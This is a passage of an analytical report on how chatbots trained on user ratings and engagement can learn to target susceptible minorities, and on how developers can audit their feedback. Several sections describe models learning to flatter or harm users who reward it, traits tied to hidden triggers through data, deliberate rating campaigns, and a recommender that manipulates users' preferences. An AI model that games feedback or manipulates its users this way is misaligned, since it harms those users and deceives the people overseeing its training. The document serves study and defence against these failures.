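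Raising $\lambda$ also weakens everything that training could teach, and the effects of mild preferences fade first. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.8 multiplies the odds by almost 3,000, while the majority's gap of 0.04 multiplies them by 1.5. A penalty strong enough to limit the influence of a small group with intense preferences would leave very little of what most users mildly prefer.

This cancellation depends on two assumptions. The first is that training reaches the optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that many practical algorithms only approximate this objective. KTO, for instance, compares each reply with an average drift over many conversations, so common contexts have some effect on rare ones. The second assumption is that the developer averages reward and penalty over the same mix of conversations. If susceptible users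 were ten times as common in the conversations used to measure drift as in those that supply the feedback, the penalty on replies to them would be ten times as large. A developer could arrange this deliberately, but only for a group it could already identify.

### When the model cannot tell, or can only guess

If nothing in the context distinguishes the groups, $q(x)$ equals $p$ everywhere, and the model has to give everyone the same treatment. Harm then pays only if

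$$p\,G > (1-p)\,L, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

With $G = L$, susceptible users would have to be a majority to bring flattery to everyone. In the café case the threshold is 4/84, or 4.8%, so the original 10% of users is enough, but 2% is not.

A drift penalty smooths out this threshold, so the odds of the harmful reply change gradually with $p$, by a factor of $e^{(pG-(1-p)L)/\lambda}$. The steady rise that Zhang and colleagues measured looks more like this curve than a sudden switch.

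Most products are somewhere between these two cases, because the context contains cues but no clear label. The same inequality applies, with $p$ replaced by the probability that a user is susceptible given the cue. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, $G = L$, and some cue appears in the conversations of 60% of susceptible users and 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 users, 200 are susceptible and 120 of them show the cue, as do 98 of the other 9,800. A user with the cue is therefore susceptible with probability 120/218, or about 55%. This is above one half, so harmful replies to users with the cue earn more reward on average than good ones. Among the 9,782 users without it, fewer than 1% are susceptible, so good replies still earn more.

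A chatbot that followed this rule would miss 80 of the 200 susceptible users. It would also mistreat 98 other people, whose thumbs-down would cancel most of the benefit. The net gain would be only $22\,G$ per 10,000 users, a very weak incentive for harmful behavior.

In general, responding harmfully to a cue raises the model's average reward when the cue is more than $\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{L}{G}$ times as common among susceptible users as among others. The table gives this threshold.

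| Susceptible share | $G = L$ | $G = 5L$ | $G = 20L$ (café case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1.8 | no cue needed |
| 2% | 49 | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 40 | 10 |

So the share of susceptible users matters a great deal when the model can't recognize them reliably, though strong preferences can make up for a weak cue. If other users barely mind a little flattery, a phrase that is two and a half times as common among the susceptible 2% is enough to make targeting them worthwhile.

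In Williams and colleagues' test with identical openings, the rate of harmful behaviour was 75% with susceptible users and 20% with others. If some signal in users' later answers set off the harmful replies, it was 3.75 times as common among susceptible users. That difference is more than enough for harmful replies to bring a net gain when susceptible users are half the population, but when they are 2%, responding to the same signal would bring a net gain only if $G$ were more than 13 times $L$. The model might, however, learn to wait for a clearer signal.

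Several cues together can also exceed the threshold of 49. If three cues are independent and each is four times as common among susceptible users as among other users, the combination of all three is 64 times as common. Long conversations and stored memories make such combinations easier to find, so adding memory to a chatbot could make targeting worthwhile even if its users and their ratings stayed the same.

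### Groups that use the product more

So far every user has supplied the same amount of feedback. If susceptible users send $m$ times as many messages as others and rate a message $a$ times as often, their share of the ratings is

$$s = \frac{p\,m\,a}{p\,m\,a + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose that 9,800 ordinary users each send ten messages a week and rate 1% of them, which makes 980 ratings. The other 200 users each send 50 messages and rate 10% of them, which makes 1,000. These 2% of users supply 50.5% of the ratings. Sending five times as many messages would alone have given them 9% of the ratings, and rating ten times the share of their messages would alone have given them 17%.

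If training gives every rating equal weight, $s$ replaces $p$ in the inequalities above. With $G = L$, these users are just past the threshold at which training rewards harmful behaviour toward everyone, even if the model cannot tell them from other users. If they also show the cue from the earlier example, susceptible users supply 98% of the ratings in conversations that contain it, so the ratings from those conversations include very few objections from the other 98 people.

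Counting silence as a reward of zero and averaging over all messages doesn't avoid this. Someone who rates a tenth as often then has a tenth of the expected gain or loss, so the heavy raters' opinions still dominate. Limiting how much each user can contribute reduces $s$, but it does little against a group that the model can recognise reliably, since $p$ hardly matters in that case.

The same arithmetic applies to people who deliberately rate heavily to cause the kind of targeted change that *LLM Hypnosis* demonstrated.

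### Training only on the best and worst conversations

Selecting training data by rating can enlarge a group's influence even if all users rate equally often. Williams and colleagues trained on the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and the lowest-rated sixteenth. With 10,000 conversations, each set would hold 625. If 200 of the 10,000 are with susceptible users and all 200 are rated highly enough to enter the top set, they make up 32% of it, which is 16 times their 2% share of all conversations.

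The 32% is an upper limit that the model would approach only late in training. If the chatbot starts by flattering 5% of susceptible users, only ten of those conversations earn a very high rating, and they make up 1.6% of the top set. These users' ratings reward flattery, and as it becomes more common, their weight in the training data grows.

The bottom set may matter more at the start. Frank replies to people who want validation presumably get poor ratings, and each one in the bottom set teaches the model to avoid frankness in such conversations. Training could therefore begin to shift the model before it has produced any harmful replies. A conversation can't be in both sets, so susceptible users can supply at most 16% of the two combined.

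This calculation assumes that the two kinds of user compete for the same places. The ranking can cover the whole population or one topic at a time, as long as both kinds are in the pool. For example, if 2% of a pool of 160 conversations come from susceptible users, those conversations fill an average of 3.2 of the ten places, which is again 32%. But if each kind of user is ranked separately, susceptible users stay at 2% of the training data.

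The paper doesn't make clear which of these happened. Its pseudocode ranks all of a round's conversations together, and the researchers' post about the work describes taking the top sixteenth of thousands. But the list of settings gives 160 openings "per environment", and the paper counts therapy talk as twelve topics times two kinds of user. Anyone who reruns the published code should check this first, because it changes the group's largest possible share of the top set by a factor of 16.

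### What holds the effect back

The model has to produce a harmful reply before users can reward it. If it does so once in 1,000 conversations with susceptible users, and a round contains 200 such conversations, a harmful reply appears about once every five rounds. Williams and colleagues were surprised at how quickly the harm appeared, because their method explored only by random sampling and the most rewarding replies often went against the model's safety training. They suggest that KTO is good at picking up small, reward-raising changes to the original harmless replies. Slightly warmer or less critical answers are common enough to sample, and each round can start where the last one ended. Limited exploration protects better against behaviour that has no mild version, such as claiming that a failed booking went through.

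A small group's influence on the optimum may not depend on its size, but a developer who stops training after three rounds may never get near the optimum. In the 2% café case, targeting can add at most 1.6 percentage points to the average, so a developer watching only the average might well stop before the model had learned to target. Williams and colleagues instead trained until the reward levelled off, which gives slow learning more time. A product that keeps retraining on fresh feedback every few hours is closer to their experiment than to a single short run.

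The remaining limit is that a real network uses the same parameters to reply to everyone, whereas the derivation assumes the model can be adjusted separately for each context. An update that makes the model more flattering with one person may also make it more flattering with others, who then rate it lower. Their ratings may pull the model back towards frankness with the susceptible user. By this reasoning, plenty of good feedback from other people should reduce the harm.

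### Clean data can sharpen a hidden behaviour

Diluting a small group's data does not always weaken its effect. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 5,000 lists of numbers, all written in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but they came from a copy of the model that had been instructed to answer only in German. (Such data can carry a trait from one copy of a model to another.) The model never answered in German when trained on these lists alone. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time when the name Michael appeared, and never when it didn't.

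Extra training steps do not explain this, because the model still learned no German after just as many steps on the original 5,000 lists. The researchers found the same pattern with other data, and even in a small image classifier. In one experiment, they trained a model on examples of gaming a test, with a prompt that asked for this. Under that prompt, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. When clean examples replaced most of the training set, the figure rose to 15.7%, while the model behaved about as well as before under an ordinary prompt.

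Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple regression. In the first 5,000 lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so it is impossible to tell from the data which of them goes with German. Training favours the smallest change that fits the data, and it is easier to attach German to the task, which fills the whole prompt, than to a single name. German then stays tied to number lists and doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without German, so only the name can account for the difference. The explanation requires clean data of the same kind. When general instructions and answers replaced the clean lists in this experiment, the model produced no German at all.

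In feedback training, the other 98% of users might supply this sort of contrast, because they discuss the same problems without the cue and reward frank replies. Their good feedback could teach the model to flatter only when the cue is present, which would make the harm more targeted but no weaker.

That is an inference, since Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and fixed, purpose-built data with no user ratings. Williams and colleagues' chatbot also learned harmful behaviour when every user was susceptible, so it didn't need the contrast. It is more likely that well-behaved users confine the behaviour to the people who reward it. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study with that result. A model trained only on problem examples adopted a persona everywhere, but when the training data also included harmless examples, it adopted the persona only in conversations with the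 trigger.

A group's influence may depend more on its head count than on its percentage of users. Williams and colleagues argue this in their post, noting that a model doesn't need 5% of its training data to be about Paris in order to talk about Paris. Clarke and colleagues found in their experiments that the same percentage of problem examples could have a strong effect in a large training set and none in a small one, and that a minimum number was necessary however much clean data they added. If feedback training works the same way, large products are more exposed than small ones with the same mix of users. When ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, 0.01% of them was 50,000 people.

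Clarke and colleagues also cite some contrary evidence from a study of training on human preferences. In that study, problem examples failed to create a backdoor that worked on every prompt when they made up less than about 5% of the data. That setting is closer to user feedback than number lists are, but a backdoor that has to work on every prompt is harder to learn than flattery for one kind of user in one kind of conversation.

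## Checking who supplies the feedback and what they reward

The calculations in the last section need numbers that a developer can get only from its own logs, such as how many people give ratings, how often they do so and what they reward. The developer can collect these before training starts. Meta has published two accounts of working with users' reactions, which give a good idea of what such a check would find and what a developer would miss by counting messages but not people.

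### What people gave hearts to

Users of Meta's AI assistant leave a Love reaction by pressing and holding a message and picking the heart. The rare Love reactions that Han and colleagues studied clustered in recommendations, personal writing and what the researchers call AI bonding. People often used them to end a conversation warmly. When the researchers read through the data, they found hearts mostly on encouraging messages, goodbyes and factual answers that seemed correct.

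Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. These hearts are hard to interpret because the user may be thanking the assistant for the whole conversation, but in the training data they count as feedback on the last reply.

The reward model was a version of Llama-3-8B that took as input up to ten turns of history, the user's latest message and the reply. Replies with a heart were labeled 1 and the rest 0. On conversations that took place after those in its training data, the model scored the reply with a heart higher in about 85% of random pairs where only one reply had a heart. It was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. It also scored some correct refusals too low, because users seldom give a heart to a refusal. Filtering out such examples barely helped, so the researchers left them in and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract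 them.

### Three versions in a live test

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and they differed only in the weight on predicted hearts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions in the live test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
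| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The replies got more cheerful but hardly changed in length. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The researchers saw the repetitive "Bye! Sending Love!" habit only in the version with the highest weight. In one case, that version repeatedly said goodbye to a person typing gibberish. But the milder version was not entirely free of the problem. In one of the paper's comparisons between it and the baseline, the reply with the higher predicted score answers a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you."

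The breakdown by type of conversation is more informative than the headline figures. Among the ten most common uses, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which are emotional conversations much like those where hearts were already common. Someone who uses the assistant for tax questions may have got the less helpful model and little of the added delight.

The smaller rise is also less certain than it looks. At a rate of one in a thousand, a million prompts yield roughly 1,000 hearts, so a 9.7% rise is about 97 extra hearts. The researchers assigned users at random to the three versions, but calculated the uncertainty as if each prompt were independent, which gave a p-value of 0.034. Hearts from the same person are probably not independent. If everyone who reacted left exactly two, the variance of the count would double and the 9.7% rise would no longer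 be significant at the usual 5% level. The 28% rise is much more certain, because each person who reacted would have to leave about nine hearts before it lost significance.

### What a missing heart means

Labelling every reply without a heart as 0 treats silence as disapproval. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe the problem with a simple product. Let $g(x,y)$ be the probability that the user likes reply $y$ in context $x$, and let $a(x,y)$ be the probability that a user who likes it reacts. The probability of a heart is then

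$$h(x,y) = a(x,y)\,g(x,y).$$

A reward model trained on hearts and the absence of hearts learns $h$, but the developer wants $g$. Its score has non-response bias because it depends on who tends to react and when, as well as on which reply is good.

The café example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose again that 2% of users are susceptible. Ordinary users leave a heart on one in 1,000 replies they like, and susceptible users on one in 100. The table gives the totals for a million replies if the chatbot treats everyone the same.

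| | Frank replies | Flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that users like | 610,000 | 586,000 |
| Hearts from ordinary users | 608 | 568 |
| Hearts from susceptible users | 20 | 180 |
| All hearts | 628 | 748 |

More people like the frank replies, but the flattering ones get 19% more hearts.

Raising hearts from 0.1% to 10% of the training data doesn't create the bias. Keeping every heart and only a random fraction of the silent examples multiplies the odds of a heart by the same number for every reply, so the order of the replies stays the same. Here the overall odds go from 1:999 to 1:9, a factor of 111. Wang (2020) proved in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that discarding negatives this way in logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, shifts the model's baseline but not the estimated effect of each feature. This holds only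 approximately for a large neural network.

Rebalancing changes the scale of the scores. Two replies with true heart rates of 0.1% and 0.2% would score about 10% and 18% after rebalancing, so a developer who adds the predicted probability to other rewards should choose its weight afterwards. Wang also showed that the precision of the estimates depends on the number of positives, not the size of the whole dataset. If a language or topic has only 40 hearts, a developer won't learn much about what its users like from a million silent messages.

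Some of the bias disappears when the reward model compares replies to the same message. If one person reacts ten times as often as another, that difference applies to every reply the person might get, so it drops out of the comparison. The bias remains if the reply affects the chance of a reaction. For example, users tend to respond to a goodbye with a heart and to a question with an answer. It also remains if the model can't distinguish between kinds of users, as in the café table.

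A developer can find out how much of a score depends on context by training a second reward model with the reply hidden. If this model picked out the conversations with hearts almost as well as the first, most of the first model's accuracy would come from recognising the sort of conversation in which people leave hearts. The 85% that Han and colleagues report does not rule this out.

There is better evidence that the model learned something about replies. On a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, the average scores of ten chatbot versions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that those versions brought in live tests. Because the prompts were the same each time, the differences in score must have come from the replies. This confirms that the score predicts hearts, but not that it predicts what silent users think. In another experiment, a reward model trained on single labelled replies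 was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on pairs. But an annotator had judged every example, so that experiment doesn't show what silent users think either.

Wang and colleagues propose a correction that separately estimates whether users like a reply and whether they react to it. They took three public datasets of labelled replies, hid all the negative labels and many of the positive ones, and tested how well different methods recovered the true labels. Treating silence as a negative explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in those labels, while their method explained 31%, 52% and 79%. A chatbot trained with the corrected reward also did better on three safety tests.

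These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the reaction rates themselves, and in their sparsest test one in ten liked replies got a reaction. If Meta's users liked half of all messages, about one in 500 liked messages would get a heart. The proof that the method is unbiased also assumes that its estimates of who liked a reply and who would react are correct. Logs contain only the product of $a$ and $g$, so any method for separating them depends on assumptions that the logs can't confirm. Asking a random sample of users for a rating, and following up with those who don't respond, would provide some outside evidence.

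### Four biases in users' signals

The second account is about Meta's social chatbots. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five things a user might do after a reply: continue within ten minutes, leave a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write a comment. Only the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up were reliable enough to use. They agreed fairly well with the reward model trained on annotators' preferences, yet the team found four biases that made them unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning:

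- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer instead. The model therefore scores a long answer above a useful question.
- Users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model learns to reward flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs a lot between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. The model can do well by recognising the topic and ignoring the quality of the reply.
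- The model relies too heavily on the user's mood in earlier turns, and gives the latest reply credit for it.

The biases against clarifying questions and towards endings match what Han and colleagues saw in their assistant, which asked fewer follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. The pattern is more convincing because the products and signals differed, although both teams worked at Meta and may have shared methods or data.

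Nie and colleagues decided to use these models only to help rank candidate replies. A chatbot writes several replies to each prompt, the reward models score them, and the best one becomes a training example if it scores high enough. The team made this decision partly because the chatbot's twelfth version failed. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time, and engagement did not improve. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

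Ranking limits the damage because it can only choose among replies that a chatbot already writes, and because other scores can outweigh the predicted thumbs-up. But it isn't a safeguard in itself. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of four candidates, but they repeated this for about 10,000 steps, and goodbyes still became more common. How strongly and how often a developer selects on the signal probably matters more than whether the method is called ranking or reinforcement learning. The cut-off can also reintroduce the topic bias, because if a predicted thumbs-up counts towards the score, topics where people press the button freely will supply more of the replies that pass.

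Developers can distort the mix of topics themselves. When Nie and colleagues looked for difficult prompts by choosing those with the lowest average scores, they got four times too many role-play and romantic prompts, because long conversations scored lower regardless of quality. They switched to prompts whose candidate replies varied most in score. They also sample conversations to match the actual or intended mix of languages, regions, purposes and conversation lengths. Checking the raw logs would not have revealed the excess, so the check is worth repeating on the final training set.

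### How unevenly people rate

Neither Meta paper shows that a fixed minority of users dominates the feedback. Both describe messages, topics and model versions, but not the number of reactions per person. A thousand hearts could come from a thousand people or from fifty people who left twenty each. Likewise, the large rise in role-play could come from a small group of devoted users, or from most people enjoying role-play once they try it.

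Other rating systems do publish figures per person, and some show very uneven participation. In Chatbot Arena, visitors compare replies from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million of its votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that did not change. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of them. The study identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a whole office, and one person may count as several. Visitors to a chatbot comparison site are also not typical users.

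On X's Community Notes, users write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, examined about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people and found that 20% of the raters supplied about 80% of the ratings. In a subset of ratings on notes about politicians' and partisans' posts, the most active tenth of raters were also more polarised than the rest. A correction that gave every rating equal weight would therefore amplify opinions that differ from the average rater's.

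Concentration matters only if the heavy raters change the result, and both teams tested this by removing them. In Chatbot Arena, the share of votes calling both replies bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month with all voters included and by 1.65 points without the most active 1%, so those voters had almost no effect on the trend. The Community Notes algorithm requires agreement between people who have often disagreed, but its heaviest raters still had an effect. When Nudo and colleagues reran it without the ten most active of its 1.3 million raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 publicly visible notes (3%) lost that status.

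Counting the people in each activity band doesn't show what share of the ratings each band supplies, so the developer needs to compute that too, which takes one more line of code. *3D Arena* (2025), a paper on a site where people vote on computer-generated 3D objects, reports a median of 8 votes per user and describes participation as broad because only 3.7% of its 8,096 users cast more than 50 votes. But those 3.7% could have cast anywhere from 12% to about 65% of the 123,243 votes.

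Regular raters can also have different standards. Arena voters with at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 percentage points more likely to reject both replies at the same point in time. The same voters also became harsher towards unchanged models as the months passed, although in 2024 their choices between two replies hardly shifted. Chen and colleagues note that an approval label from one year does not mean the same thing as one from the next. A developer who pools thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from different periods could mistake this drift for a difference between models, or between long-standing users and newcomers.

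### Who is missing

People who never rate are harder to study because they leave no ratings to count, but ordinary logs can still put an upper limit on how many people rated. In the Google coding assistant that Nam and colleagues studied, the roughly 200 rated turns came from about 120 conversations. So at most about 120 of the 372 developers rated anything, and about two-thirds or more gave no rating in nine weeks.

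Users don't always use the thumbs buttons to report the most serious problems. Frik and colleagues gave people scenarios and watched how they tried to report the problems in them. People readily used the thumbs for an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. For something potentially harmful, or what looked like a technical fault, some at first skipped the thumbs and looked for a reporting link or customer support, because they thought the thumbs were only a vote. A developer that trains only on thumbs may therefore have few examples of the replies it most needs to discourage.

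Feedback also underrepresents moderate experiences. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), ratings of an assistant that guides people through practical tasks clustered at one and five stars. Sharma and colleagues suspect a similar pattern in the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from Claude's users, and warn against directly comparing rates in rated conversations with rates in ordinary traffic. Annotators' ratings can't simply replace the missing ones, because annotators in the task-assistant study agreed with each other about 80% of the time but with the users' own ratings only 61% of the time.

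Comments users write in the chat cover more conversations than feedback buttons do, but they are also biased. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two public collections of chatbot conversations and found many complaints in later turns and very little praise. The messages that led to replies users praised were slightly more toxic than average, possibly because some users thank a chatbot for going along with a nasty request.

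Survey researchers often correct for missing groups by weighting. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) describes raking, which adjusts respondents' weights until their mix matches that of all users on known characteristics, such as country or frequency of use. This helps if respondents resemble the non-respondents in the same category. But if a group makes up 10% of users and 0.1% of ratings, each of its ratings has to count about a hundred times as much as before, so a few unusual people can determine how the whole group's views are represented.

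### A short audit list

A developer needs only three things for a basic audit: a log of ratings with a scrambled identifier for each user, a log of all conversations, and rough topic labels. The audit should cover at least these four points, both for the raw logs and for the data that will go into training:

- Raters per thousand users. Count the different people who left at least one rating in a month, with separate figures for positive and negative ratings. A large number of ratings says little if the same people supply them every month.
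- Share of ratings from the top 1%. State whether this means 1% of raters or 1% of all users: if 20 users in 1,000 rate, the top 1% of raters are only 0.02% of users. Then retrain the reward model without these people and check which replies change places.
- Topics over-represented. Divide each topic's share of the ratings by its share of all messages. In the most over-represented topics, read a sample of highly rated replies and look for goodbyes, flattery and other features that attract reactions without helping anyone.
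- Missing groups. Compare raters with all users by language, region, length of membership and amount of use, and look through complaints and support requests for problems that never appear in the ratings. This works only for groups that the developer can identify, and no log has a column for susceptible users.

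## Choosing a measure of success: evidence from recommender systems and companion chatbots

A developer who knows where its feedback comes from still has to choose a metric for training to increase. For products that depend on attention, such as social media feeds and companion chatbots, the metric is usually some form of engagement, like minutes spent, messages sent or days of use. Engagement has an advantage over thumbs and hearts because every user produces some. But people differ enormously in how much they use a product, so a few of them can still determine the result of training.

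### How 2% of users can raise the mean by 29%

Suppose a companion chatbot has 1,000 active users. On a typical day, 20 of them spend 200 minutes each with it and the other 980 spend 10 minutes each. The mean is 13.8 minutes. If a new version leads the 20 heavy users to double their time, the mean rises to 17.8 minutes, a gain of 29%, while the median stays at 10. To produce the same gain, the other 980 would each have to spend about four more minutes a day.

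Heavy users also supply a large share of the training data. The 20 heavy users account for 29% of all minutes before the change and 45% after it. If the developer samples conversations in proportion to time, nearly half of the next version's training data will come from 2% of users.

Participation in political discussion on social media is similarly uneven. *Individual users' participation on political Facebook pages* covers more than 2.5 million people who interacted with 320 pages of major German parties in 2017. Many took part only once, while a sizeable group active on many pages wrote most of the comments. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, describes the same pattern across earlier research, in which a tiny minority posts most political content and most users only watch.

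Hyperactive users can change what a recommender system (a program that picks posts, videos or products for each user) shows to others. When researchers trained two kinds of recommender on simulated political networks, the suggestions depended on whether the method took hyperactive users into account. The researchers could also manipulate the results by placing hyperactive accounts at well-chosen points in the network.

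But heavy users can also improve recommendations. In other experiments on standard datasets, giving more weight to very active users with unusual tastes made recommenders less biased toward popular items, and sometimes more accurate overall. These users' ratings are a good guide to less popular items, such as obscure films.

### Breadth and depth

Nie and colleagues' work on Meta's social chatbots is a rare public account of a company choosing chatbot versions by engagement. They use two measures. For breadth, let $Y_{i,d}$ be 1 if user $i$ engages on day $d$ of a test and 0 otherwise. With $n$ users and $D$ days,

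$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} Y_{i,d}\right).$$

This is the share of days on which an average user is active. For depth, let $S_i$ be the user's total engagement over the whole test. Then

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i > 0}.$$

An appendix gives total messages sent as an example of $S_i$, so depth is probably the average number of messages sent by people who sent at least one.

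A heavy user can contribute far more to depth than to breadth. If the 20 heavy users in the example already open the chatbot every day, doubling the time they spend on it doesn't change breadth but raises depth by 29% (using minutes as a proxy for messages).

Breadth is still an average, so a small group can move it when most people seldom use the product. If users are active one day in seven on average, and 2% of them go from that rate to daily use, breadth rises by 12%. Someone who comes back daily because the chatbot is fun also counts the same as someone who can't stay away.

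Depth can also mislead because a new version can change who gets counted. If it attracts 100 extra people who spend two minutes each, depth in the example falls by 8%, even though nobody has cut back. If it drives away 100 of the light users, depth rises by 3%. Dividing by everyone assigned to the test, active or not, would avoid this, though heavy users would still dominate the total.

### Eight week-long tests

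In each test, the team typically gave 10% of traffic the new model and another 10% the current model. The table gives the changes in percent, with approximate 95% margins. The last two columns show how often two reward models scored the new model's replies higher than the current model's. One reward model was trained on conversations with real users and the other on internal conversations.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred by user-traffic model | Preferred by internal model |
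|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 4.0 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

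The best breadth result (8.8%) and the best depth result (19.4%) come from different versions. Nie and colleagues count seven successes on each measure, but not the same seven, since version 8 lost a little breadth and version 12 lost depth. Four versions gained on both measures by more than the margin of error.

Version 13 is the most interesting for the question of heavy users. People were active on only slightly more days, but those who wrote sent about a fifth more. Everyone may have chatted a little longer, or heavy users may have accounted for the increase. In the thousand-user example, the 20 heavy users could produce the whole 19.4% by going from 200 minutes each to 334. The paper does not report whether heavy users drove the gains, and the published averages are consistent with both explanations. The team calculated its margins from each user's total, so it had the data to compare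 light and heavy users.

The team gave "power user retention" as one reason for balancing short and long conversations in its training data. In another experiment, it compared training on prompts from the latest model's traffic with training on prompts from older versions' traffic. The fresh prompts increased depth by 10.6% but breadth by only 1.6%. That could mean that fresh data improve every conversation, or that they mostly suit the users who supply a lot of them.

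### What version 12 got wrong

Training overfitted Version 12 to the reward model, so it produced kinds of replies that scored high but for which the scores no longer predicted what people liked. Because of this failure, the team treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and now aims for about 60%.

The table only weakly supports the 65% rule. Versions 11 and 14 also exceeded 65% on user traffic, and they were among the most successful. The team also watches for disagreement between the two reward models, and version 12 stands out more on that measure, with a gap of 27 percentage points (the next largest was 11). With only one clear failure, either rule could fit the data by coincidence.

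The live test was useful here because it showed that a model that scored well with the reward model did less well with people. It would not detect a model that people spend more time with even though it harms them. Encouraging someone's dependence on a chatbot would count as an improvement in both breadth and depth, and a week is too short to see most of the consequences.

### When people use what they don't want

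More use can be a poor sign of success even when it comes from all users. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm promoted with what users said they wanted. At the time, the algorithm predicted whether someone would reply to a tweet, share it, spend two minutes on it or engage in several other ways.

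In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users and installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. The comparison with followed accounts matters because people who see angry tweets may have chosen to follow angry people.

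The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. They also left readers with a lower opinion of the other side. Readers said they wanted to see the algorithm's choices slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted to see its political tweets less, by 0.18, which the overall average doesn't show.

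Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so a company that judged by time would easily have decided to keep it. Asking users would have shown that they were almost indifferent to the algorithm overall and unhappy with the political tweets it selected.

Milli and colleagues then picked the ten tweets that each person had rated highest from the roughly twenty collected. This list was less angry and less partisan, and it made readers happier, but mostly because it included fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so when people say they want less abuse, they seem to mean less abuse of their own side. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and people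 did not see more content from their own side.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and twenty tweets are a small pool to choose from. The study measured immediate reactions. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting two weeks to three months, in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents. The study also did not compare heavy with light users, so it is evidence that engagement can differ from what people want, but not that a minority of users causes the difference.

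### Systems that learn to change their users

An algorithm can also raise engagement by making people easier to please. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, show how this could happen in a small simulation. A recommender offers a user 30 articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The probability of a click depends on the user and the source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from either of the other sources. Every article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side afterwards, up to a limit of 75%.

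The researchers trained the recommender by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for clicks over the whole session. They chose a simple method that provably converges to the best policy, so that a failure to find the manipulative one couldn't be blamed on poor training. With left-wing users it learned a strategy in three stages:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it shows centrist and left-wing articles and finds out what the user clicks on.
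2. In the second quarter, it mainly shows right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicks on.
3. In the second half, it shows left-wing articles to a user who is now keener on them.

It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user, whose tastes it could not shift, mostly got centrist articles. The strategy also carried over to four kinds of user absent from training.

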